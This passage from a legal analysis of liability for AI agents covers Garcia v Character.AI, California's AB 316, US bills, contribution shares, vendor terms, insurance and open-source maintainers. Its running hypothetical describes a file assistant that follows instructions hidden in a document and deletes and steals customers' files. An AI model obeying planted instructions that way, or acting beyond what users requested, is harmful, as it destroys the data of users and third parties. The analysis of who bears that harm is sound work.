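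Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google employees had originally built the underlying model, that Google had contributed technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services. The court held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer that had substantially participated in the integration. A Google spokesperson disagreed, telling Law360 that the company had not created the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

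The court also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. This claim requires actual knowledge, and the alleged evidence included Google's internal research into the dangers of its own models. Safety research can therefore help a claimant prove what a model maker knew, but a company that does not test its model risks a negligence claim for failing to do so.

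No court decided whether the allegations were true. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle similar lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

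*Garcia* is therefore useful to claimants mainly as an example of how to plead a case against a supplier. Other courts do not have to follow it. Google was also allegedly much more closely involved than an ordinary model maker, which sells access to thousands of businesses and may not know what each is building.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has removed one defence from AI cases. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present:

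- any other affirmative defence;
- evidence about causation or foreseeability;
- evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

In September 2025, the California Legislature adopted amendments clarifying how the law affects other defences and evidence. In the file assistant case, California law would stop the model maker from arguing that it is not responsible because the model acted autonomously when it followed the document's instructions. The model maker could still argue that the harness's permissions caused the deletions, that nobody could have foreseen this type of harm, or that the office-software firm was at fault for ignoring the warning. The harness builder and the firm could make the same kinds of argument against the other parties.

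AB 316 does not create a new claim, so the victim must still prove negligence or a product defect. It bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, a prohibition the law firm Baker Botts calls narrow. The prohibition may also be easy to avoid in part, because defendants can argue instead that the AI's behaviour was unforeseeable. The law should be more effective when a jury divides the blame, because evidence of others' fault must concern a "person or entity". Defendants therefore presumably cannot reduce the victim's compensation by asking the jury to assign 30% of the fault to the AI.

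### Federal policy in late 2026

No federal statute divides liability among the companies behind an agent. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, takes a similar view. At the end of September, AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety values, which President Trump described only as "morally binding".

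On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify the consequences for noncompliance, and that few precedents establish who pays for damage by a rogue agent. If the question is left to lawsuits, judges will therefore have to divide liability between developers and users, and they will do so slowly and perhaps differently in each state.

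Members of Congress have proposed several ways to divide the responsibility:

| Proposal | Developers | Deployers or users |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products | Liable under a separate section |
| Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by agents | Liable for reckless design | Liable for reckless deployment |
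| Trahan's draft CLAIM Act | Liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Not the draft's main target |
| Warner's AI AGENT Act | Consumer agents would need limited, revocable authorisation from users and would have to keep records of their actions | Leaves open who pays for an agent's mistakes |

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems, which would settle the dispute over whether they are products. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, private claimants, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue developers. The *AI LEAD Act* also includes a title on unconscionable limits on liability, which matters for small companies that have to accept a model maker's standard terms.

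Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced their bill around 1 October. It covers both criminal and civil liability for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley described the civil standard as recklessness in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), whereas Stanciuc describes a duty to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking ability. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known and serious risk, so a merely careless developer would escape liability under Hawley's description but not under Stanciuc's.

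Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes furthest because it would impose liability even without carelessness. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would also make it easier for third parties such as Z's customers to sue. Senator Mark Warner's bill would do more to provide evidence than to assign liability. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to "book a good hotel in New York" and chooses a far more expensive one than the user expected. The records would show what the user had authorised, but not who should pay the difference.

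Most of these proposals refer to developers and deployers or users, so how they would treat a harness builder that neither trains the model nor uses the agent would depend on how they define those terms. This is a serious question for the file assistant, because its harness builder made some of the worst decisions.

None of the bills is likely to pass soon. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), but President Trump could veto them.

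### Is existing law enough?

Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, needs only targeted changes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, and compares the difficulty of proving causation to problems that courts already handle in medical malpractice cases. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. Ohm added that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could also provide a basis for action, but encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers as well.

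Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Claimants would then have to prove negligence while the standards of reasonable care are still developing. Even so, he expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks courts can often infer fault without examining the inside of an AI system. For example, the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light may be enough. This is persuasive when one company is responsible for the car, but less helpful when an agent has several suppliers, because an unauthorised deletion shows that something went wrong but not whose part failed. Courts have traditionally made this inference only when the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm. The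 inference therefore works best against the company that runs the agent, which can then pursue its suppliers.

Other scholars see gaps that judges may be unable to fill. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* for legal changes that would make AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Weil is concerned, as quoted by Stanciuc, that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main US hacking law requires intent, which is difficult to attribute to anyone if an agent breaks into a system on its own initiative.

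Christina Lee of the University of San Diego identifies a different gap, in agency law, which imposes duties on a principal, who gives instructions, and an agent, who carries them out. An AI agent's developer is neither, yet it can influence every transaction, for example by making a shopping agent favour retailers that share their revenue with the developer. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that gaps remain, especially for model developers.

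The two camps are partly discussing different kinds of accidents. Existing law can deal with a harness builder that skips an easy check, provided the victim can get the evidence. It doesn't deal satisfactorily with cases where everyone took reasonable care and the agent still broke into a server. Weil's point about intent is strongest for criminal law, since a victim can sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended harm. But the victim must still prove a duty of care and a breach, and both were in doubt in IMDA's case.

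### The business customer's claim

Suppose a common-law court hears the business customer's claim for 800,000 euros. The elements of negligence apply to the four parties as follows:

| Defendant | Duty of care | Breach | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-software firm | Yes: the claimant is its customer | Strong case: staff ignored a warning that was cheap to investigate | Switching the assistant off would have prevented the whole loss |
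| Harness builder | Probably: it sold the harness to handle customers' files | Strong case: unchecked updates, and deletion without asking | Checking or delaying the release would probably have prevented the loss |
| Model maker | Uncertain: it had no dealings with the customer | Depends on how well comparable models resist hidden instructions | The model obeyed them in 80 of 100 test runs |
| Volunteer | Doubtful | Two-factor login costs little, but the registry did not require it | Two-factor login would have stopped this attacker |

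By January 2028, nearly two years after the attack on LiteLLM, it was foreseeable that a malicious package could steal and destroy customers' files. The harness builder may object that it could not foresee an attacker hiding instructions in the text a document reader returned, but that objection concerns the manner of the harm rather than its type.

Purely economic loss is a more serious obstacle. The Product Liability Directive excludes it, and common-law courts often refuse compensation for it in negligence unless the two sides had a special relationship. American product liability has a similar limit. If deleted files count as property, the customer can claim the cost of restoring them and probably the business it lost as a result. Otherwise, its claims against the harness builder and the model maker could fail even if it proves carelessness. US courts have disagreed in insurance disputes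 about whether lost data is property damage, so the outcome is uncertain.

The customer's strongest claim is therefore against the office-software firm, with which it has a contract. The contract may limit what the firm must pay, and a court may reduce the compensation if the customer carelessly failed to keep backups. The customer must also prove its loss of 800,000 euros, for example with invoices for reconstructing its records and evidence of orders it could not fulfil.

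If the customer sued in the United States, it could demand the firm's security warnings and agent logs before trial and usually obtain relevant records from companies it had not sued. The customer could then more easily find out what the model maker knew about hidden instructions before deciding whether to sue it too.

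## Dividing the cost among the liable parties

The business customer and the 400 consumers may each win against more than one company. A court must then decide how much the victims can collect from each company, and how much each company bears after the companies have claimed reimbursement from one another. Suppose a court has found the model maker, the harness builder and the office-software firm (the deployer) liable for the whole 1,000,000 euros. The harness builder is a small company and can pay only 150,000 euros.

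### How courts set the shares

The simplest method is to give everyone an equal share, which is the starting point in section 426 of Germany's Civil Code. A court can also compare how careless each party was (relative fault) or how much its conduct contributed to the harm (causal contribution). Under England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, judges consider both blame and causation to set a "just and equitable" share that reflects each party's responsibility. In most US states, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault.

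Any one of the three companies could probably have prevented the loss, so causation alone gives no basis for charging one more than another. By that measure, each company caused 100% of the loss, and scaling the shares to total 100% gives each a third.

The parties differ more in fault. The harness builder made two bad choices that it could easily have avoided, while the deployer ignored one warning. The model maker's failure is the hardest to call careless. Suppose the court therefore assigns 60% to the harness builder, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the model maker. Another judge might reasonably give the deployer more for ignoring the warning.

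Strict liability makes it harder to divide the cost among the companies. A consumer's case under the Product Liability Directive may end without any findings about carelessness. National law governs recourse claims between the companies, which may then have to litigate fault, something the consumer did not have to prove.

### When one company cannot pay

Under own-share liability, which lawyers call several liability, each company owes the victims only its own percentage of the claim. Under joint and several liability ("joint liability" in the table), the victims can recover the whole claim from any one of the companies. The table shows each party's final cost in euros.

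| Party | Share of fault | Own-share liability | Joint liability, shortfall spread in proportion | Joint liability, model maker's reimbursement capped at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | 10% | 100,000 | 212,500 | 50,000 |
| Harness builder | 60% | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Deployer | 30% | 300,000 | 637,500 | 800,000 |
| Victims | – | 450,000 | 0 | 0 |

The harness builder owes 600,000 euros but pays only 150,000, leaving a shortfall of 450,000. Under own-share liability, the victims bear this loss. Under joint liability, the other two companies split it in the ratio of their shares, 10 to 30, so the model maker pays an extra 112,500 and the deployer an extra 337,500.

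German law spreads a shortfall this way, but not every legal system does. If the deployer had paid the victims and could claim only 10% from the model maker, it would bear 750,000 euros. The method for setting shares also matters. With equal shares, the model maker and the deployer would each pay 425,000 euros, which is double the model maker's cost in the table.

The Product Liability Directive and English law impose joint liability. American states differ widely. Florida generally uses own-share liability, and California applies it only to non-economic harm such as pain and distress. In Texas, a defendant is normally jointly liable only if its share of responsibility exceeds 50%. That rule would not help the victims here, because the only company above 50% has run out of money.

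The best argument for joint liability is that the victims had no say in who built the harness, while the deployer chose the builder and could have checked its finances. This argument is weaker against a model maker that sells the same access to thousands of companies and may not know which harness a customer uses. But someone has to bear the 450,000 euros, and the model maker can absorb or insure it more easily than the victims can.

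Settlements can change the result too. Suppose the model maker settles with the victims for 40,000 euros before the trial. Some courts would subtract that 40,000 from the claim against the other companies. Others would subtract the model maker's full 10% share, which is 100,000 euros, and the victims would lose the 60,000 euro difference. Victims who expect the second rule need a good estimate of the model maker's share before they accept an offer.

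### Adding a volunteer with 10,000 euros

Now suppose the court also holds the volunteer liable, with a 20% share, and the volunteer has 10,000 euros. If the companies keep the same proportions among themselves, their shares fall to 8%, 48% and 24%.

| Party | Share of fault | Own-share liability | Joint liability, shortfall spread in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 20% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
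| Model maker | 8% | 80,000 | 210,000 |
| Harness builder | 48% | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Deployer | 24% | 240,000 | 630,000 |
| Victims | – | 520,000 | 0 |

Under joint liability, the model maker and the deployer pay almost all of the remainder. If they took everything the volunteer owns, the model maker would save 2,500 euros and the deployer 7,500, which would hardly cover their legal fees for proving the volunteer was at fault.

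Under own-share liability, the victims lose 70,000 euros more than they did without the volunteer, because the court has moved part of the blame from companies that can pay to a person who cannot. The model maker saves 20,000 euros and the deployer 60,000, so both have a good reason to blame the volunteer, even if neither expects the volunteer to pay. The same problem arises if a court can assign a share to the missing attacker. If the court assigned half the fault to the attacker and divided the rest among the three companies as before, the victims would lose 650,000 euros.

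### What the standard contracts provide

Companies can agree on a different division in advance. They usually use a cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain both. So do Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which governs business use of the code editor Cursor, and the Services Agreement that OpenAI issued in May 2025. OpenAI replaced that agreement with a version dated 1 January 2026, which has the same cap according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for agents.

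| Company | Cap on compensation | Company's indemnity covers | Customer's indemnity covers | Agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fees for the previous 12 months | Intellectual-property claims | Claims about the customer's or its users' inputs, or use that breaks Anthropic's policies | Customer must judge whether outputs suit its use and need human review |
| OpenAI | Fees for the previous 12 months | Intellectual-property claims | Claims about the customer's own applications or content, or use that breaks the agreement | User is responsible for an agent's actions and purchases, and for supervising it |
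| Anysphere | Fees for the previous 12 months | Intellectual-property claims | Claims that the customer's data infringes rights, or use that breaks the agreement | Customer bears all risks of running code automatically |

Such terms would produce the 50,000-euro cap in the earlier table if the deployer had paid the model maker 50,000 euros in fees over the previous year. If the harness builder had a similar cap, based on 40,000 euros in fees, the deployer could recover only 90,000 euros from its two suppliers and would bear 910,000 itself. The deployer might recover even less, because Anthropic's and Anysphere's terms also exclude compensation for lost data. It would have to argue that it was claiming the money it had paid to victims, and that this counts as a direct loss.

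Smaller customers have lower caps on what they can recover. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to people who sign up without a business agreement, set the cap at six months' fees or 100 dollars, whichever is greater. A subscriber paying 20 dollars a month could therefore recover at most 120 dollars. For trial products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the cap at 12 months' fees or 1,000 dollars, whichever is lower.

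None of the three companies' indemnities would help in the file assistant case. They cover claims that the product or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, but the victims' complaints are about deleted and stolen files. Google Cloud likewise describes its indemnity for generated output as protection against intellectual-property claims. Anthropic's indemnity may not cover even a copyright claim if the claim arises from combining the model with another company's technology, which is what a harness does.

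The customers' indemnities are more likely to apply. The malicious instruction reached the model inside a customer's document, so a model maker with Anthropic's terms could argue that the victims' claims relate to "Inputs". OpenAI's 2025 wording is broader and would cover a file assistant that calls its model, since that is plainly a customer application. Both companies exempt indemnities from the cap, so if the clause applied, the deployer would have to reimburse everything the model maker had paid the victims and would end up bearing 850,000 euros. The deployer could reply that the model maker was at fault. Anthropic's terms exclude allegations that arise from Anthropic's own violations of law or breach of the agreement, and courts often interpret an indemnity narrowly when it would cover a party's own carelessness.

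These contracts set a low limit on what the deployer can recover from the model maker, but may set no limit on what the model maker can recover from the deployer. OpenAI's version for US federal agencies omits the customer's indemnity, and its cap does not apply to injury or death caused by negligence. But federal law restricts open-ended indemnities by agencies, so this is weak evidence that a private customer could negotiate the same terms.

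Anysphere's one promise relevant to a poisoned package is to make commercially reasonable efforts, in line with industry standards, to stop its service from transmitting malicious code. A harness builder bound by this clause would probably breach it by installing every new package release unchecked. The liability cap would still apply unless the customer proved gross negligence (very serious carelessness) or wilful misconduct.

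### Who answers for the agent's actions

The newest clauses deal with agents directly. OpenAI's November terms make users responsible for the access and instructions they give an agent, for reviewing what it does, and for raising payment errors with their bank. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for actions as well as inputs. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud extended its list of forbidden uses to customers' AI agents in October 2026.

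Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) explains such clauses unusually clearly. Vercel, which hosts web applications and offers AI tools that can change them, holds customers responsible for the tools' mistakes because customers choose the settings and permissions. It also holds them responsible for any outside agent they connect to their account, since Vercel cannot determine afterwards which of that agent's actions a customer knew about. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from Vercel's October terms that disclaims liability for all loss from actions by Vercel's tools or outside agents.

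Vercel's reasoning is sound when a customer knowingly gives an agent too much access, but it does not justify making the customer pay when the agent exceeds its settings or the supplier has chosen dangerous defaults. In the file assistant case, the harness builder gave the assistant permission to delete without asking. The users did not choose that setting, and the deployer may never have looked at it.

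### Why the terms do not bind injured outsiders

The 400 consumers never agreed to the model maker's terms, so the 50,000-euro cap does not reduce what the model maker owes them. If the deployer went bankrupt, the consumers could still pursue the model maker for the full amount for which it is jointly liable. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, but it applies only between Anthropic and its customer. Anysphere's terms give no rights to anyone outside the contract except its affiliates, so the victims cannot enforce Anysphere's promise about malicious code.

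The same cap does limit recourse. England's 1978 Act, for example, leaves in force contracts that regulate or exclude contribution between liable parties. The last column of the first table assumes that the deployer pays the victims and then seeks reimbursement. If the victims collected from the model maker instead, the cap would not protect it against their claims. Because these caps apply to both sides, the model maker might also struggle to recover more than 50,000 euros from the deployer, unless it could rely on the uncapped indemnity. The cost to each company can thus depend on whom the victims choose to sue.

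A liability cap in the business customer's own contract with the deployer could bind the customer, but many countries restrict such terms. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and limits on its liability for other harm it negligently causes must be reasonable.

### What insurance adds

Insurance can cover damages that a liable company cannot pay. If the harness builder had a policy that paid 450,000 euros, it could pay its full 60% share. The model maker's cost would fall from 212,500 euros to 100,000, and the deployer's from 637,500 to 300,000. Under own-share liability, the policy would instead benefit the victims, who would receive 450,000 euros more.

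If the chance of such an attack were 1% a year, the cover would be worth 0.01 × 450,000 = 4,500 euros a year before the insurer's costs and profit. Under joint liability, 3,375 euros of that benefit would go to the deployer, which could reasonably pay more for a harness whose builder is insured. But one malicious release can hit all of a builder's customers at once. If 20 of them had similar losses and the policy paid at most 450,000 euros a year in total, each would get only 22,500 euros.

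#### The new exclusions

Ordinary business insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. Many insurers in the United States use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes form CG 40 47 as removing general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third form applies to separate product liability policies.

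Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the forms' definition of generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code. The models in today's agents fit this definition. Because the exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, an insurer could also use it to deny coverage to the harness builder or the deployer, even though neither trained a model. They could answer that the harm arose from a bad package and careless permissions, but a model generated the requests that started the deletions.

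The new forms may change less for deleted files than they appear to. ISO's standard liability policy has stated since the early 2000s that electronic data is not tangible property, so it often did not cover lost files anyway. Deployers are more likely to be covered by a cyber policy or by professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. They should check those policies for separate AI exclusions. Smart Insurance AI (2026), an industry blog, reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators to approve their own exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion is especially relevant because it was written for policies that include professional liability.

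A regulator's approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not add it to every policy. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal has seen more insurers file to use the ISO forms. Insurance News quotes a forecast that the 2026 renewals will give the first real indication of how widely insurers intend to use the forms. The law firm Fenwick compares this change to what happened with cyber risk. Insurers first covered cyber losses without mentioning them, then excluded them from ordinary policies and sold separate cover.

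#### Policies for AI failures

Separate insurance for AI exists, but what it covers depends heavily on how the policy defines a failure. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for claims over AI tools that underperform. As first announced, it would pay if a tool's performance had dropped below the insurer's initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

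Such a condition suits a model that deteriorates after an update, but it suits the file assistant poorly because the model would probably have obeyed the hidden instruction just as often on its first day. A buyer should therefore ask whether the policy covers an attack on an agent that is otherwise working as usual, the agent's actions as well as its statements, and a third party's lost data. The buyer should also compare the policy limit with the share it could owe after a shortfall. A deployer that insured only its expected 30% share of a 1,000,000-euro loss would have bought less than half the cover it needed.

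### Common drafting errors

The written agreements that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems concern information and technical help, so companies still need to decide who pays. Contracts for agents often go wrong in these ways:

- **The indemnity is worth more on paper than in practice.** An unlimited promise from the harness builder is worth 150,000 euros if that is all it has. The deployer should require proof of insurance or a guarantee from a richer parent company.
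- **The contract treats an open-source author as a supplier.** A clause that requires the builder to obtain indemnities from "all suppliers" is impossible to fulfil for a volunteer who has signed nothing and whose licence disclaims liability. The builder should answer for the packages it selects. A marketplace can be different: Anysphere's *Cursor Marketplace Publisher Terms* apply to everyone who submits a plug-in, so those authors do have a contract.
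- **Nobody defines when the agent is out of bounds.** The Malaysian law firm HHQ suggests a compromise in which the supplier indemnifies the deployer only when an agent exceeds its instructions. In its own example, a customer mistypes an order number and a shop's agent cancels somebody else's washing machine. The agent arguably followed its instructions, so the indemnity might not pay. The file assistant stayed within its permissions but did something no user had requested, and the clause should specify which of the two counts.
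- **The deployer promises more than its suppliers do.** If it accepts liability of 800,000 euros to a customer and its suppliers' caps total 90,000, it has to insure or absorb the difference. A complete waiver of recourse, like the one EU law recognises for small software makers, leaves an even larger gap.
- **The right to reimbursement expires too early.** Anysphere's business terms give customers one or two years from the event to sue, depending on the type of claim. The period for consumers under the Product Liability Directive can start later and last longer, so the deployer may lose its claim against the supplier before a consumer sues.
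- **The indemnity is uninsured.** Liability policies often exclude obligations that a company has only because it accepted them in a contract. A harness builder that promises to cover losses for which the law would not hold it liable should get its insurer's agreement before signing.

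## What an unpaid maintainer can be asked to bear

The volunteer in the file assistant case could pay only 1% of the loss, but could have stopped the attack with two-factor login, which is free and takes a few minutes to turn on. A maintainer who cannot pay for a harm may still be well placed to prevent it, so it helps to separate four things people ask of maintainers: paying damages, meeting legal duties, answering customers' compliance questions, and following basic security practice.

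The table's criteria for each demand are whether the maintainer knows how people use the package, can prevent the harm, can afford the cost, and can stop without a penalty. The last criterion matters because a volunteer never promised to continue.

| Demand | Knows how people use the package? | Can prevent the harm? | Can afford it? | Can stop without penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay damages | Rarely | Sometimes | No: one claim can exceed everything the maintainer owns | No: claims over old releases can arrive years later |
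| Meet legal duties, such as reporting attacks within 24 hours | Rarely | Partly | Not without time and legal advice | Only if the duty ends when the work does |
| Answer compliance questions | No: the customer knows its own product better | Seldom: an answer fixes nothing | Only if few companies ask, or if they pay | Yes, unless a contract requires answers |
| Follow basic security practice | Does not need to | Yes, for every user at once | Yes, if it takes minutes | Yes |

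### Pay, workload and quitting

Much of what people know about maintainers' working lives comes from Tidelift's mid-2024 survey. heise's *Many open source maintainers quit* reports that the survey covered 437 maintainers, 45% of whom had more than ten years' experience, and that 22% had quit and another 38% were considering it. Help Net Security reports that 50% disliked being paid too little or nothing, and 43% said the work added to their personal stress. Only 3% had received income from open-source foundations, and 1% from governments or other public bodies.

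These figures are only a rough guide to how many maintainers leave. People who have left open source altogether are unlikely to fill in a survey for maintainers, so the survey may miss most of them, and the 22% probably includes many people who dropped one project and kept another. Many people who consider quitting also never do.

Miranda Heath's 2025 report on burnout draws on academic literature and community discussion, according to *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes*. It does not supply a newer count, as the 60% figures for unpaid work and for quitting or considering it match Tidelift's. Heath explains on the Open Source Pledge website that the risk of burnout rises when work demands more energy than a person can restore. A new legal duty or a customer's questionnaire adds to the demands on a volunteer and usually brings no money or help. In a DEV Community post, one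 maintainer responds to complaints about unfinished fixes by listing debts, a full-time job, a young family, a parent's death and a wife's serious illness.

The number of security reports has grown since that survey. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026), a study by the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF, counted 394% more published vulnerabilities across some 14,000 open-source projects in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Lawson cites figures from NIST, the US standards agency, as confirmation, but they show submissions rising by only about a third. The 394% figure is higher partly because more projects were tracked, and it adds up vulnerabilities across repositories, so one flaw may be counted many times. NIST's figure is probably the better guide to how fast reports of new flaws are growing.

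Lawson attributes a significant part of the increase to AI-based scanning tools and warns that some of their findings may be false alarms. A maintainer has to read a false report before rejecting it. If checking a report takes an hour and one in ten is real, the maintainer spends ten hours checking reports for each real flaw found, before starting to fix it.

### Companies' compliance questions

Many volunteers do not know that the Cyber Resilience Act places no duties on them. Of the 109 non-commercial developers in Lawson's January 2026 survey, 61% were unsure whether the Act affected them and 13% believed it applied to their contributions. The Commission's guidance came out six months later, so the confusion may have lessened. A volunteer who wrongly believes the Act applies can easily mistake a customer's questionnaire for a legal demand.

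Companies have good reason to send such questionnaires. In the same survey, 51% of manufacturers relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes, and only 34% regularly assessed the security of the open-source components they used. 39% did not know whether they would contribute security fixes in future, and 20% had already decided not to. From December 2027 these companies will have to show that they checked their components, and asking the maintainer is the cheapest way to begin.

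Some companies were sending such demands before the Act existed. In January 2022 Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, published an email from a large company demanding answers within 24 hours about Log4j, a Java package with a serious flaw. curl is not written in Java and does not contain Log4j. Stenberg is paid to work on curl, but not by this company, and he offered to answer once it had bought a support contract.

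One questionnaire is only a nuisance, but half-hour questionnaires from 500 manufacturers would take the maintainer 250 hours, or more than six full working weeks. Most of the answers would be of little use, because the maintainer of a PDF reader cannot say whether a product that feeds the reader's output to an AI model is safe, and the manufacturer has to work that out itself.

Only the maintainer knows certain facts, such as how many people can publish a release and whether they all use two-factor login. A maintainer could state these once on a public page and refer every company to it. Anything more is a service. The maintainer can refuse to provide it or, under the Commission's guidance, sell it as optional support without becoming a manufacturer.

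### What an "as is" licence does

The disclaimer in an open-source licence can protect an author in two ways. First, as a term of the licence, it limits the claims of anyone who accepts the licence. In the file assistant case, that includes the harness builder but not the assistant's customers. Second, it is a public notice that the author takes no responsibility for how the software performs. Where a duty of care depends on the author having taken on responsibility, the notice can help show that no duty arose, even towards people who never accepted the licence.

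In *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association & Ors*, an English case about lost cryptocurrency, bitcoin developers relied on the disclaimer in their software's MIT License as a notice. The judge, Falk (2022), accepted that the disclaimer was relevant to whether the developers owed a duty of care, but would not have decided the case on it at that early stage. Falk doubted that a reasonable person would read the clause as meaning that people who controlled a bitcoin network took no responsibility for any aspect of its operation. The Court of Appeal later reversed the decision without discussing the disclaimer.

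The notice is most useful against claims for purely economic loss, because for those claims English law requires a special relationship between the two sides, which usually means the defendant took on responsibility. It is weaker against claims for injury or damaged property, where a duty of care can arise without such a relationship. So whether deleted files count as property matters to the volunteer as well as to the companies. The volunteer has an advantage over the companies, because the UK's main restrictions on disclaiming liability for negligence apply to businesses and would not invalidate a hobbyist's disclaimer.

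Publishing something for free does not automatically create a duty of care. Falk relied on the UK Supreme Court's distinction between making things worse for people, which negligence law generally forbids, and failing to make things better, which it generally allows. A maintainer who carelessly publishes a release that deletes files has made things worse, while one who never adds a safety feature has usually only failed to make things better.

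The volunteer's weak password protection is harder to classify. An attacker did the harm, and English law rarely makes one person pay for another's crime, but it makes an exception for defendants who created or increased the danger. The business customer could argue that the volunteer did so by protecting a widely installed package with a single password. The volunteer could reply that the registry allowed this and that the customer was a stranger. The volunteer probably has the better argument, since Falk also treated the unlimited number of possible claimants as a reason against imposing a duty.

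### *Tulip Trading*: can developers owe duties to strangers?

Falk gave that judgment in a case brought by Tulip Trading, a company associated with Craig Wright, an Australian who claimed to have invented bitcoin. Tulip said that it owned bitcoin worth about 4 billion dollars and that a hacker had taken the private keys, the secret codes an owner needs to move the coins. It sued the people who it said controlled the software of four bitcoin networks. It did not accuse them of the theft, but wanted them to write a software change, known as a patch, that would give it back control of the coins.

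Tulip mainly argued that the developers were fiduciaries, people who, like trustees, must put someone else's interests before their own, because only they had the passwords for changing the official code and bitcoin owners depended on them. Falk rejected this in March 2022 because having power over someone does not by itself make a person a fiduciary, the developers were a changing group who had never promised to keep working, and the patch would benefit Tulip alone. The patch could even hurt a rival claimant to the same coins, who might then sue the developers in another country.

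The negligence claim failed too. Tulip's loss was purely economic, and it complained that the developers had not acted. Falk also doubted that they could insure themselves against claims from everyone who lost a key, whereas owners could keep spare copies of their keys. Still, she thought it arguable that developers who change software must take reasonable care not to harm its users, for example by introducing a malicious bug.

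In February 2023 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed Tulip's case to continue. Birss (2023), in *Tulip v Van der Laan and ors*, built the argument for a duty in steps:

1. The developers decide which changes go into the software, so they make decisions on behalf of everyone who owns bitcoin.
2. Owners cannot avoid relying on those decisions, so they have arguably entrusted their property to the developers.
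3. The developers therefore arguably must not add a feature that benefits themselves and weakens the owners' security.
4. Because nobody else can put a fix into the official code, the developers may also have to fix bugs that people report to them.
5. They may even have to move an owner's coins to safety, once a court has decided whose coins they are.

The later steps of the argument are weaker, and Birss acknowledged that a win for Tulip would require a significant development of the law. The court decided only that there was a serious issue to be tried. Much depended on how much control the developers had, which was disputed. They said that they belonged to a large, shifting group of contributors, and that the operators who process bitcoin transactions would refuse to run Tulip's patch. If so, the developers had much less control than Tulip alleged, but the court could not settle the point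 without a trial.

The trial never took place. Tulip dropped its claim soon after the High Court found in a separate case that Wright was not bitcoin's inventor. LexisNexis dates Tulip's notice to 16 April 2024. Mondoh (2025), in *When Code Creates Duty*, stresses that the Court of Appeal did not establish that such duties exist. A future claimant can therefore cite the ruling only to show that the argument deserves a hearing.

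#### How much of this applies to a package?

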